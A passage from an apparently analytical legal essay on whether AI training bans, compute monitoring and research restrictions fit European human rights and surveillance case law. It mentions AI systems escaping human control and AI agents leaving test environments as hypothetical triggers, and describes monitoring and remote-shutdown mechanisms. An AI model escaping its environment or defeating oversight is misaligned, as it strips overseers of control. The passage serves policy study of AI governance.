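| Doctors understood the diseases and agreed that the vaccines were safe and effective | Experts understand hacking and pandemics fairly well but dispute whether AI could escape human control |
| One fine, of at most about €400 | A reporting duty could carry a similar penalty; a training ban stops the activity itself |
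| Exemptions on medical grounds and, exceptionally, for conscience | The MIRI draft allows possible exceptions to its training ban, for uses such as medicine |
| Exclusion from preschool ended when compulsory schooling began | MIRI's halt might last for decades |
| About 100,000 children vaccinated a year, with five or six cases of serious, potentially lifelong harm | Nobody can count the discoveries that a research ban prevents |

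The last row is easy to overlook. The court could see what harm the vaccination duty did, because doctors had to report suspected serious side effects. When a research ban prevents a discovery, nobody knows what has been lost, so a government may sincerely believe that its ban does very little harm.

The judgment has limits even within medicine. Toebes, in *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, notes that the court relied on the best interests of children, so its reasoning does not transfer directly to compulsory vaccination against other diseases. Nugraha, Montero Regules and Vrancken (2022) read the ruling as letting states require childhood vaccination if they take all necessary precautions. The one dissenter, Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek, wanted the court to examine each disease separately. His approach would suit AI, where evidence on pathogens is of little use in assessing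 loss of control. The case helps a government most when it defends modest duties to test models and report the results. It helps much less with a ban on research, because such a ban restricts expression, which the margin of appreciation for health policy was not designed to cover.

### Why multiplying probability by harm is not enough

The Czech government had figures for the harm its vaccines caused, but a government worried about human extinction has no comparable figures and may be tempted to multiply the size of the harm by a guess at its probability. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. No restriction on research is likely to cause that many deaths, so every restriction seems justified.

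But the same calculation justifies almost any restriction, even when the danger is remote. A one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000 expected deaths, which a government could cite as grounds for closing university departments or reading private messages. If officials also count future people, each trillion of them adds another million expected deaths. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented event from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would give eight expected deaths, so the whole case for the restriction would rest on a number the government had picked.

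The calculation also leaves out how much the restriction would reduce the risk. If a ban reduces a one-in-a-million risk by 1%, it saves 80 expected lives rather than 8,000. The ban may also create tiny risks of its own, for example by delaying a vaccine or a safety technique that would have prevented some other catastrophe. Anyone who thinks those risks are as large as the one the ban removes has an equally good argument against the ban.

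Human rights law has a more basic objection to simply adding up expected deaths, which is that a court has to decide what the state may do to the particular person in front of it. If the court only added up deaths, a large enough number of possible victims would outweigh anything the state did to her, and the essence of her right would give her no protection.

Anderljung and Hazell compare the number of misuses times their average harm with the number of legitimate uses times their average benefit. They suggest this as a guide for decision-makers, not as a legal test. The comparison is reasonable for email fraud, because investigators can count cases and estimate losses. For extinction, there are no cases to count, and the size of the harm outweighs every other term.

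Someone who favours the calculation can reply that ignoring magnitude is irrational too. Engineers rightly take more care over a dam above a city than over one above an empty valley, even if the two are equally likely to fail. If a court demanded the same probability for human extinction as for a single shooting, it could let the state act to prevent the shooting but not the extinction. Some small probabilities can also be estimated from data. The American nuclear regulator uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core, and engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable data on the events that could lead to an AI catastrophe, but that lack of evidence doesn't justify treating a huge harm like an ordinary one.

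After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia collected records on about five million people and searched them for young Muslim men with a student background who might be terrorists in hiding. In a 2006 ruling on this screening, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state may act on a lower probability when the threatened harm is greater. But it required a sufficient probability, based on facts, even for the gravest harm, and it held that the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough. Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* applies a formal method of balancing to this kind of case.

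This seems the right approach to AI as well. The size of a possible catastrophe can lower the probability that a state has to show at the last step of the test, but it is not evidence that a measure works or that a milder one would fail. Anderljung and Hazell argue that very large harms also justify spending more on a well-targeted intervention. A government that fears extinction should therefore be willing to pay for good inspectors and tests before it broadens its restrictions.

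### Alexy's weight formula

Many lawyers doubt that the last step involves reasoning at all. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy replies that balancing has a rational structure. Under his "Law of Balancing", set out in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, the more a measure harms one right, the more important the competing interest has to be. Under a second law, the more serious the interference, the more certain its factual basis has to be.

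Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, combines these ideas in a "Weight Formula". With the threat on top and the restriction underneath, it is:

score = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

- I₁ is how badly the protected interest would suffer if the state did nothing, and I₂ is how badly the restriction affects the right. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights of the two interests, meaning their general importance before anyone looks at the facts. If they are equal, they cancel out.
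- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the claims on each side. A claim is certain (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4).

A score above 1 favours the restriction, and a score below 1 makes it disproportionate. At exactly 1 the sides tie, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. His standard example is tobacco. Smoking seriously damages health, and requiring warnings on cigarette packets interferes only lightly with the manufacturers' freedom to do business, so the warnings are easy to justify. A complete ban on tobacco would interfere seriously with that freedom and need a much stronger defence.

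Courts don't calculate such scores. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes even that Alexy's theory is representative of how the German constitutional court applies proportionality. The formula is still useful for showing which assumption decides a case.

Suppose the threat from AI is serious (4), the claim that it exists is merely not evidently false (1/4), the abstract weights are equal, and the effects on researchers are certain (1). A research ban is a serious interference, so it scores (4 × 1/4) ÷ (4 × 1), or 1/4, and fails. A reporting duty is a light interference, so it scores (4 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1), or 1, and ties. Stronger evidence of the threat would raise both scores.

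| Reliability of the threat | Reporting duty (light) | Approval before large training runs (moderate) | Research ban (serious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Plausible (1/2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Certain (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The research ban never does better than a tie, even if the catastrophe is certain to happen without it. This result is hard to accept when the catastrophe is extinction. It occurs because the scale stops at "serious", so one person's death and everyone's death both score 4.

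Raising the abstract weight of life doesn't solve this. If life counts for four times as much as free research, the ban ties on the weakest evidence, but it would also tie if the threat were to only one person. A longer scale is a better answer. Alexy allows for nine grades, which would run from 1 to 256 if each were double the one before. Extinction at 256 with a reliability of 1/4 comes to 64. The ban then ties if its seriousness is 64, the lowest of the three "serious" grades, and fails if it is one grade higher, a difference on which two reasonable judges could easily disagree.

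Scoring harm in proportion to the number of deaths would be worse. If one death scores 4, then 8 billion deaths score 32 billion, and the ban scores 2 billion even on the weakest evidence. That brings back the problem with expected deaths.

A sensible compromise is to add one grade above "serious", worth 8, for the destruction of humanity. The ban would then score 1/2 on the weakest evidence, 1 when the threat is plausible and 2 when it is certain. The size of the harm would make a difference, but no government could justify a ban on research with only a claim that nobody had disproved. No authority supports the figure of 8, and another assessor could defend 16, which would make the ban tie on the weakest evidence.

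The reliability scale has a similar problem at the other end. A far-fetched claim that nobody can refute still scores a quarter as high as a proven one, so a court has to reject such claims before it starts weighing. Reliability also differs from probability. An engineer may have excellent evidence that a failure is very unlikely, but the formula has no separate variable for probability, so an assessor would have to reflect this by rating the threat as less serious.

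A high score also does not oblige a state to act. *Una vez más*, a critique of the formula's mathematics, treats the laws of balancing only as limits on discretion.

Other critics object to balancing itself. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* takes its title from the complaint that the interests being balanced have no common measure, but it accepts that this complaint matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts that Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the German constitutional court, worried that judges who review statutes for proportionality take over the work of parliaments. His worry is reasonable here, because a judge is no better placed than a legislator to compare the risk of extinction with the loss of scientific freedom. A court can more easily check whether the legislature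 left itself a way to correct a mistake.

### Safeguards that make an uncertain restriction easier to defend

In the table's ties, weak evidence supports a light restriction, plausible evidence a moderate one, and only reliable evidence a serious one. A legislature can write this into a law with graduated triggers. For example, the law could require every developer of large models to report its safety incidents. If the reports showed AI agents repeatedly leaving their test environments, developers would have to bring in outside inspectors. If escapes continued, the agency could suspend the type of training involved for six months. The triggers should be events that people outside the government can verify, and the law should fix them in advance so that a minister can't adjust them to suit a decision already made.

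A trigger is useless if only the catastrophe itself sets it off. This is a serious difficulty with AI because a system able to defeat human control might give no clear warning first. The best response is to choose early signs as triggers, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and accept that some will be false alarms. A false alarm is tolerable if the resulting restriction is short and narrow.

Expiry dates help for a similar reason. In the Czech case, the court counted the time limit on the children's exclusion in the state's favour. To renew a ban that lapses after a year, the government has to make its case again with newer evidence. Without an end date, the ban's opponents have to show that the danger has passed, and nobody can prove that AI will never cause a catastrophe. One year is more suitable than five because tests of AI models go out of date quickly.

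Legislators can renew powers out of habit, though. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US government later used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, and it lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date therefore works best alongside a periodic review by people who did not design the control, and they should examine the harm it does as well as the danger it is meant to reduce. Czech health workers report suspected side effects, and an AI agency could likewise publish how many applications it refused, how long the others waited and which projects their owners abandoned.

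A government should publish its evidence for a restriction, though the European Court of Human Rights does not set an especially high standard for this. The court was satisfied when the Czech health ministry put the minutes of its expert vaccination committee online, even though a forum for public discussion had apparently stopped meeting by 2018. A complete account of a test in which an AI model helped someone design a pathogen might itself be dangerous, so the responsible agency could publish the test's method and conclusions and let a judge see the rest in private.

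Compensation reduces the burden on people who are restricted for everyone else's benefit. The Strasbourg court called it relevant to the assessment of compulsory vaccination in the Czech Republic, but gave it no decisive weight because none of the applicants had been vaccinated against their will. Czech law had dropped no-fault compensation in 2014 and restored it, at the state's expense, only in 2020. A state that stops an approved training run halfway could pay for the wasted computing time, which would also give it a reason to consider the decision more carefully. Payment is a poor remedy for a scientist who may not publish, because her readers still cannot read the paper.

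These safeguards cannot justify a measure that doesn't work or that has an equally effective, milder alternative. They matter at the last step, where they support the best argument for acting early, which is that governments can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot undo extinction. The argument is weaker if the restriction does lasting damage, for example by causing research groups to break up and their members to leave the field. It is also hard to apply to a halt that might last decades. Governments could divide such a halt into renewable periods of a year or two, but then companies might stockpile chips and prepare to start training the day each period ended.

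## Assessing compute monitoring under European surveillance case law

A limit on AI training works only if the state can find out who has AI chips and roughly what they are used for. The state therefore has to monitor data centres and their customers, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on the monitoring of innocent people since 1978, mostly in cases about letters, telephone calls and email. Compute monitoring differs from telephone tapping in ways that often help the state, but those rulings are the closest guide to how a European court would treat it.

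### Eight methods, from registers to remote shutdown

Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement requires states to accept "continuous on-site verification" at every facility with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues let the Coalition Technical Body choose the methods but suggest most of those in the table. Article V adds a register of chip locations and serial numbers, which each state must update at least every 90 days. Customer identification is already used in banking.

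| Method | What the state learns | When it touches private life or correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where chips are and how many there are | Hardly ever for a company; at once if it lists a named person's own machine |
| Customer identification | Who rents chips | When the provider records a person's name, before any job runs |
| Location checks | Which country or building a chip is in | When the chip is in a device that somebody carries or keeps at home |
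| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | When officials link the readings to one customer |
| Workload declarations | What each job is for | When they reveal who is behind a job or describe that person's unfinished work |
| Cameras and inspectors | Who comes and goes, and what is on desks and screens | On arrival, because staff have private lives at work and business premises can count as a "home" |
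| Re-running workloads | The code, the data and the result | When officials copy files, which may include emails or medical records |
| Remote disabling | Nothing | When it cuts off a service that people use to communicate |

The order is only rough. Power readings for a whole building reveal less about any individual than a copy of that person's passport does. Remote disabling comes last because it can do the most damage, although it reveals nothing. A company cannot avoid the issue by calling its records commercial, because in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), a case about the search of a lawyer's office, the Strasbourg court held that private life extends to work.

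*Breyer v. Germany* (2020) is a helpful precedent for customer identification. Germany required telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The court upheld this requirement by six votes to one, since the companies did not have to record whom their customers called. It would probably also uphold a similar rule for people who rent large numbers of chips, if the rule required recording only their identity.

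Some of the methods can replace each other. Training a model requires its chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so Article VII lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips. A data centre with slow connections can still answer users' questions but can hardly train a large model, so nobody needs to read the questions to check that it isn't training one. Where this works, an inspector will struggle to show that access to the files is necessary.

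Article VII also requires operators to switch off their chips whenever the technical body thinks its methods cannot provide enough assurance. A court might accept a shutdown at a data centre that had turned inspectors away. It would find it harder to accept one if the data centre had cooperated fully and the only problem was that the inspectors' equipment did not work, because the state's own lack of information is a poor justification for a restriction.

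### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the method closest to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from being diverted to countries such as China. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

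An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less.

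The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, claims that these checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This seems right for a chip in a Frankfurt data centre, because locating it to within 1,000 kilometres reveals nothing about anyone's life. A mechanism that reported a laptop's exact position would be different. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the Strasbourg court treated satellite tracking of a bombing suspect as an interference with his private life, though a less serious one than listening to his conversations.

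Nvidia has moved ahead of the law. At the end of November it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A condition that a company sets for its own customers is not by itself a state interference. But Eastland reports that the software can track chips for US government audits, and when a government obtains the records, human rights law becomes relevant. (Whether the United States owes privacy duties to customers abroad is a separate question.)

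### The surveillance cases before 2021

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers objected to a law that let the authorities open letters and listen to telephone calls without always telling the people concerned afterwards. None of the five could show that the state had put him under surveillance. The court let them complain anyway, because secret surveillance could otherwise escape review. It found no violation. The law required factual grounds for suspicion, limited each order to three months, and had a parliamentary board and an independent commission check how ministers used it. The court considered supervision by a judge desirable in principle but did not require it.

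By the same reasoning, a researcher who rents chips could probably challenge a secret monitoring law itself if she had no way to learn whether officials had opened her files and no tribunal could find out for her.

The searches in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) began without a suspect. Germany's foreign intelligence service scanned international telecommunications for catchwords connected with dangers such as terrorism and arms trafficking. A German journalist living in Uruguay complained, together with a man who took messages for her, and the court rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It relied on six minimum requirements that it had developed for telephone tapping. The law has to state

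- which offences can justify interception,
- whose communications the authorities may intercept,
- how long they may do so,
- how they examine, use and store the data,
- what precautions they take when passing it on, and
- when they must erase it.

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls. Mobile operators had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to everyone's calls. Officers needed a court order but did not have to show it to the operator, so they could listen without one and nobody outside the service would know. A chip that reported directly to a government agency would have the same weakness. A legislature can avoid this by requiring the data centre's operator to hold the records and release them only when shown an authorisation.

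In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two members of a Budapest watchdog group challenged a law on anti-terrorist surveillance. The law let officers secretly search homes, open post and record electronic communications with the justice minister's approval, and it was loose enough to cover practically anyone. The court required surveillance to be strictly necessary, both to protect democratic institutions and to obtain vital intelligence in the particular operation. It also regarded a minister as the wrong person to decide whether surveillance was necessary. The same objection would apply if a minister for AI approved inspections of AI companies.

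### The four stages of bulk interception

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was copying huge amounts of traffic from international internet cables. Campaign groups and journalists complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the British government argued that the copying barely affected most people's rights, because computers discarded nearly everything before an analyst could see it.

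The court accepted part of the argument. It held that the right to private life applies from the moment of collection, but that copying and immediately discarding a message is not a particularly significant interference. The interference grows as the process continues. The judgment (text on lagen.nu) divides bulk interception into four stages, each with a counterpart in compute monitoring.

1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a time. A compute agency would collect meter readings and records of jobs.
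2. Computers search the material with "selectors", such as an email address. In a data centre, software might flag any job that kept 500 linked chips busy for a month.
3. An analyst examines what the search has found. For compute, an official would open the customer's file and perhaps ask to see the code.
4. The agency retains the data, uses the results and may share them. A compute agency might send a report to a prosecutor or an international body.

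The most useful point in the ruling for a government is that bulk interception does not depend on suspicion of a particular person. The court explained that the purpose of such interception is in principle preventive and that it can reveal previously unknown threats. A state looking for a secret training project is in a similar position because it cannot suspect a customer it does not know about.

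In return the court required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

The court found several faults in Britain's system. A minister issued the warrants without independent approval. The applications did not state which categories of selectors GCHQ would use, and analysts could add a selector linked to an identifiable person without prior approval from anyone else in the agency. The minister's certificates were supposed to limit what analysts could read, but they used phrases as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". A certificate that let an AI agency examine "material relevant to AI safety" would also be too broad.

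The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to private life, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). By then Britain had already replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a senior judge must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant.

The court ruled on Swedish signals intelligence the same day, in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). A special Swedish court approved each operation in advance, which the Strasbourg judges considered an important safeguard. They still found a violation, by fifteen votes to two. Sweden had no effective review afterwards, did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and lacked a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. An AI law could easily repeat the last defect, because a company's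 source code may contain no personal data either. An agency could not safely assume that this allows it to keep the code forever.

### The eight safeguards in a compute monitoring law

To decide whether a bulk interception system is lawful, the court examines whether national law clearly defines eight matters. The table shows how they apply to compute monitoring and to the MIRI draft.

| What the law must define | What a compute monitoring law could provide | What the MIRI draft provides |
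|---|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising monitoring | Finding training runs above a stated size | Similar: finding prohibited activities such as large-scale training |
| Circumstances in which it can affect a person | Jobs that use more than a stated number of linked chips | Any use of chips in a facility above the 16-chip limit |
| Procedure for authorisation | An independent body approves the facilities and types of flag each year; a search by name needs separate approval | The technical body chooses the methods; the United States and China can each veto them |
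| Selection, examination and use of material | Officials record their reasons before opening a file and use it only to enforce training limits | Supervised, logged access to data for reported training runs; no comparable rule in Article VII |
| Precautions when sharing it | Only confirmed violations leave the agency, and recipients must store them securely and restrict further sharing | The technical body shares information on declared runs with the United States and China |
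| Duration, storage and erasure | The agency deletes unflagged records after 30 days; the authorisation lapses after a year | Monitoring is continuous; Article VII sets no date for deletion |
| Independent supervision | An outside inspectorate can read the access logs and stop a search | The US-Chinese Executive Council oversees the technical body |
| Independent review afterwards | Anyone who suspects misuse can go to a tribunal that can order deletion | Article VII gives customers no remedy |

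The draft does well on its grounds for monitoring, which are much narrower than national security. Its oversight is not independent enough, because every body in the table's last column answers to the governments doing the monitoring. The draft leaves many details to annexes, and a European state that joined could add the missing safeguards in its own legislation if the technical body allowed a national judge to refuse an inspection.

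The court assesses a surveillance system as a whole, so weakness on one criterion need not make the system unlawful. For example, it accepted that broad grounds for interception could be lawful if other safeguards compensated for them. But it called independent authorisation fundamental, and a government should not expect other safeguards to compensate for its absence.

Confidential material needs extra protection. The court found that Britain also violated freedom of expression by failing to protect journalists' material properly. A newspaper might rent chips to search a few million leaked documents, and an inspector who looked at the job could identify the source. Article VII allows less intrusive verification at facilities sensitive for national security, but it has no equivalent for newspapers, hospitals or law firms. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues accept that the technical body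 should not see sensitive user data and that verification should be narrow "when possible".

### Differences between data centres and telephone lines

The largest difference between compute monitoring and GCHQ's surveillance is secrecy. GCHQ could not warn its targets, so the European Court of Human Rights excused it from telling them and relied on others to protect their interests. An operator will usually notice an inspector in the server room or a meter on its power supply, and it can complain the same day. That reduces the risk of abuse. Without the need for secrecy, the state also loses its justification for vague rules and for not telling customers, so a court may expect more openness than it did from GCHQ. Unannounced inspections would still need some secrecy, but officials could tell customers about them afterwards.

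Much of the work that chips do involves no communication, such as training a model on satellite pictures of wheat. A model that answers the public's questions, however, handles very private communications, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. The same chips may do both kinds of work in one day, so a law meant to detect training should forbid officials to read users' conversations.

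Records about computing may also be less revealing than records about communications. In the British case, the court was not persuaded that collecting data about messages was less intrusive than collecting the messages themselves, because such data can show whom people know, where they go and what they read. A log of chips used per hour shows none of this. A competitor could learn a great deal from it about a company's plans, but it reveals little about anyone's private life, except perhaps when the customer is a single scientist whose log shows when she works and how often she fails.

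The state's case is also weaker when the data centres are domestic. The court accepted bulk interception largely as a tool of foreign intelligence, and it observed that governments may have less intrusive ways to obtain the communications of people on their own territory. A government can order a domestic data centre to answer questions and fine it for lying, so it needs a stronger justification than GCHQ did for collecting data in bulk.

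### Inspectors, shared servers and copied files

Cases about business inspections fit data centres more closely than cases about telephone cables. In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), Norwegian tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The companies objected that the server contained employees' private emails and information belonging to other businesses. The court found no violation by five votes to two.

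The Court regarded the demand as an interference with the companies' premises and correspondence but allowed a wider margin of appreciation because the measure was aimed at companies, not individuals. The tax office had also taken precautions by giving notice well in advance and keeping the backup copy sealed until it had dealt with the companies' complaint. It had to destroy the copy after the audit.

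Cloud servers also mix the data of many customers. To re-run a job, inspectors need its code and often its data, and they may be unable to copy these without also taking other customers' data. The Norwegian case suggests that an agency may still copy mixed data if it seals the copy while customers' objections are pending and deletes it after the check. Inspectors could reduce the problem by re-running the job on the data centre's machines. Article IV of the MIRI draft already forbids inspectors from removing data from the site when they examine large training runs.

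Such precautions were missing in *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), where tax officials entered business premises and copied or seized accounts and other documents. The court found a violation because Italian law gave the officials almost unlimited discretion over when to inspect and what to examine, and the businesses had no effective way to have a judge review the inspection. The court told Italy to change its rules.

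An AI inspectorate therefore needs written criteria for choosing which facilities to visit. These could include a facility's size, a mismatch between its power use and its declared work, or selection by lottery. A published lottery, though random, leaves officials with less discretion than a power to visit any facility they like.

Both cases concerned temporary visits, whereas Article VII envisages continuous verification. Scher and colleagues compare this to the American practice of stationing two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The comparison supports permanent inspection of dangerous equipment, but not permanent access to the data customers store on it, because a nuclear plant, unlike a data centre, does not hold other people's correspondence. A resident inspector could therefore monitor the meters all year but would need a separate reason to open a customer's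 file.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

Remote monitoring could make resident inspectors unnecessary. On-chip mechanisms might report what a chip does or let the Executive Council switch it off. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that mechanisms able to resist covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is the nearest precedent. In 2017 the Russian security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Some of the messages used end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo. Telegram replied that it could not comply without creating a weakness that would affect every user. The court found a violation of the right to private life. It reasoned that the weakness would expose users indiscriminately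 and that criminals could exploit it too. It also mentioned other ways to investigate suspects.

A government that ordered a backdoor in every AI chip to read the work of a few suspected violators would be doing much the same thing. Millions of innocent users would bear the risk, and the government could not promise that only its own officials would ever use it. A less dangerous design would have the chip report only its location or the number of operations it had performed, with a digital signature to prove that nobody had altered the report. That would not expose a customer's files unless an attacker could use the reporting channel to reach the chip's memory. A legislature should require independent testing for that weakness before it makes a mechanism compulsory.

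A switch that disables chips remotely does not reveal anybody's data, so a privacy complaint against it would be weak. But a thief who obtained the code, or an official who made a mistake, could shut down hospitals and banks as well as illegal training runs. The switch would be easier to defend if it worked separately on each facility instead of stopping every chip at once, needed the consent of two independent authorities, and gave the operator time to save its work. Even a lawful shutdown would restrict other rights, including, in Europe, the owner's property rights, and the surveillance cases do not settle whether those restrictions are justified.

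### Retention against a "present or foreseeable" threat

The EU Court of Justice has been stricter than the Strasbourg court about keeping records on the whole population. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), it held that EU law generally forbids states from requiring telephone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications and movements in case the police need it later.

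The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed an exception to its ban on general data retention for a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A government may then order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data, but only for as long as is strictly necessary, and it can renew the order if the threat persists. A court or independent administrative body must be able to make a binding decision on whether the threat exists and whether the government has met the conditions.

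The word "foreseeable" means that a government that fears an AI catastrophe does not have to wait until it is close. The EU court also defines national security more broadly than the Siracusa Principles do. Its definition covers threats from activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures, or directly threaten its population, whether or not they involve force, so a rogue AI project would fit more easily.

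But the threat must still be genuine, and the court required sufficiently solid grounds. The July attack on Hugging Face and the British tests of OpenAI's Astra model could support an order to keep records of very large training runs for a year. They would be weaker grounds for recording every use of every chip. The ruling concerns telecommunications law, so it applies to data centres only by analogy, and it binds only EU member states.

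Renewal can become routine, as it did with the Patriot Act. In October 2021, France ordered companies to retain data for a year, and in October 2022 it issued a new one-year order. A compute monitoring law could require the government to show at each renewal what it had learned from the records, which is harder than repeating that the threat remains.

Like the Strasbourg court, the EU court treats identity records more leniently. In 2024 it allowed states to require companies to retain internet addresses, even for investigating ordinary offences, provided the companies keep them strictly separate from data that could reveal people's private lives. A chip law could copy this by storing customers' names apart from records of their computing jobs and letting officials link the two only after an alert.

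### How closely to watch clusters of different sizes

A state can judge which clusters it needs to monitor partly by how long each would take to reach the compute thresholds in the MIRI draft. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format on which the draft bases its count. Sixteen H100s at half that speed perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins under the draft, in about 14 days, and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, would halve these times. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters.

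| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 250 | 22 hours | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Annual inspections of a 16-chip cluster would give a state several chances to stop a prohibited run, so the state has no good reason to install a camera there. An operator with 250 chips could complete such a run between two updates of the draft's 90-day register, so the state needs more frequent checks, such as monthly power readings. A data centre with 100,000 chips could complete one within a working day, and only continuous measurement would catch it in time.

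A law that applied the same methods to all these clusters would intrude more than necessary on the small ones or fail to control the large ones. The draft lets the technical body vary its methods based on how likely a facility is to be used for AI, and a national law should explicitly include size in that decision.

The calculation also supports leaving clusters below the limit mostly alone. Someone could link ten hidden clusters of 16 chips each and reach 10^24 in about five months, if the connections were fast enough. A state can look for that by checking the sales records of people who buy chips in bulk, which is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone who owns a few.

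### What an alert can justify

Most alerts from compute monitoring may be wrong. Suppose that cloud companies have 100,000 customers, 10 of whom are secretly running prohibited training. Suppose also that the monitoring software detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical because no such system exists to measure. The software would flag 9 violators and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only 9 of about 1,009 alerts would be correct, and one violator would escape.

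An alert that is wrong more than 99 times in 100 can justify questioning the customer or checking records the provider already has, but not copying the customer's files. Automatic shutdown would be far worse, because a thousand people would lose their machines so that the state could stop nine. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU court similarly required a person to re-examine each positive result of automated analysis before the state took any measure against anyone based on it.

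A second check makes it much more likely that a flagged customer is a violator. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 violators and 10 innocent customers remain flagged. Nearly half of inspections would then find a violator, which is a reasonable basis for carrying them out. But assuming independence is optimistic. A weather-forecasting firm whose power readings resemble those of a secret AI laboratory may also have similar network traffic.

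The state can flag even fewer innocent customers by screening fewer people. A customer who only ever rents a few chips would need years to complete a prohibited run, so there is little reason to screen her. If only 500 customers rent 250 chips or more, and all 10 violators are among them, screening only those customers with the same software would flag 9 violators and about 5 innocent customers.

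## Assessing restrictions on AI research and publication

Compute monitoring can only find projects that use many chips. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, some dangerous projects will become too small to detect. The MIRI draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as hardware. But "research" covers several activities, and the law protects some of them far more strongly than others.

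### From having an idea to paying for a laboratory

A state may never restrict what a person thinks. Article 18 of the ICCPR allows limits on how people manifest a religion or belief, but none on thought itself. Article 19(1) protects opinions just as absolutely, and the UN Human Rights Committee counts scientific opinions among them. A state therefore cannot lawfully forbid a researcher from working out in their head how to halve the cost of training a model, or from thinking that superintelligence would be wonderful. This holds however great the danger, because courts do not balance absolute rights against other interests.

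| Activity | Main protection | What a state needs to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and holding opinions | ICCPR 18 and 19(1); European Convention 9 | No justification is possible |
| Experimenting | ICESCR 15(3) | The conditions in ICESCR 4, which safety rules meet more easily than bans on a subject |
| Publishing | ICCPR 19(2); European Convention 10; ICESCR 15(3) | A permitted aim, necessity and proportionality, with evidence about the particular text |
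| Teaching | The same articles, and the right to education in ICESCR 13 | Much the same as for publishing |
| Funding | A general duty to develop science in ICESCR 15(2) | Usually little, if the money is public; a ban on private funding restricts the research itself |

Experimenting and publishing are harder to separate in AI than in virology. An experiment on a virus needs a laboratory, whereas an AI experiment may consist of running a few hundred lines of code that the researcher also intends to publish. A law can still separate the two by regulating experiments above a stated size without regulating what researchers write.

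Withdrawing public funding is the mildest option. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous, but privately funded work remained legal. In their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting the publication and funding of AI research. A government lawyer would assess these two restrictions separately, because nobody has a right to a grant, whereas publication is the most strongly protected activity that a state may restrict.

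### What General Comment 25 permits

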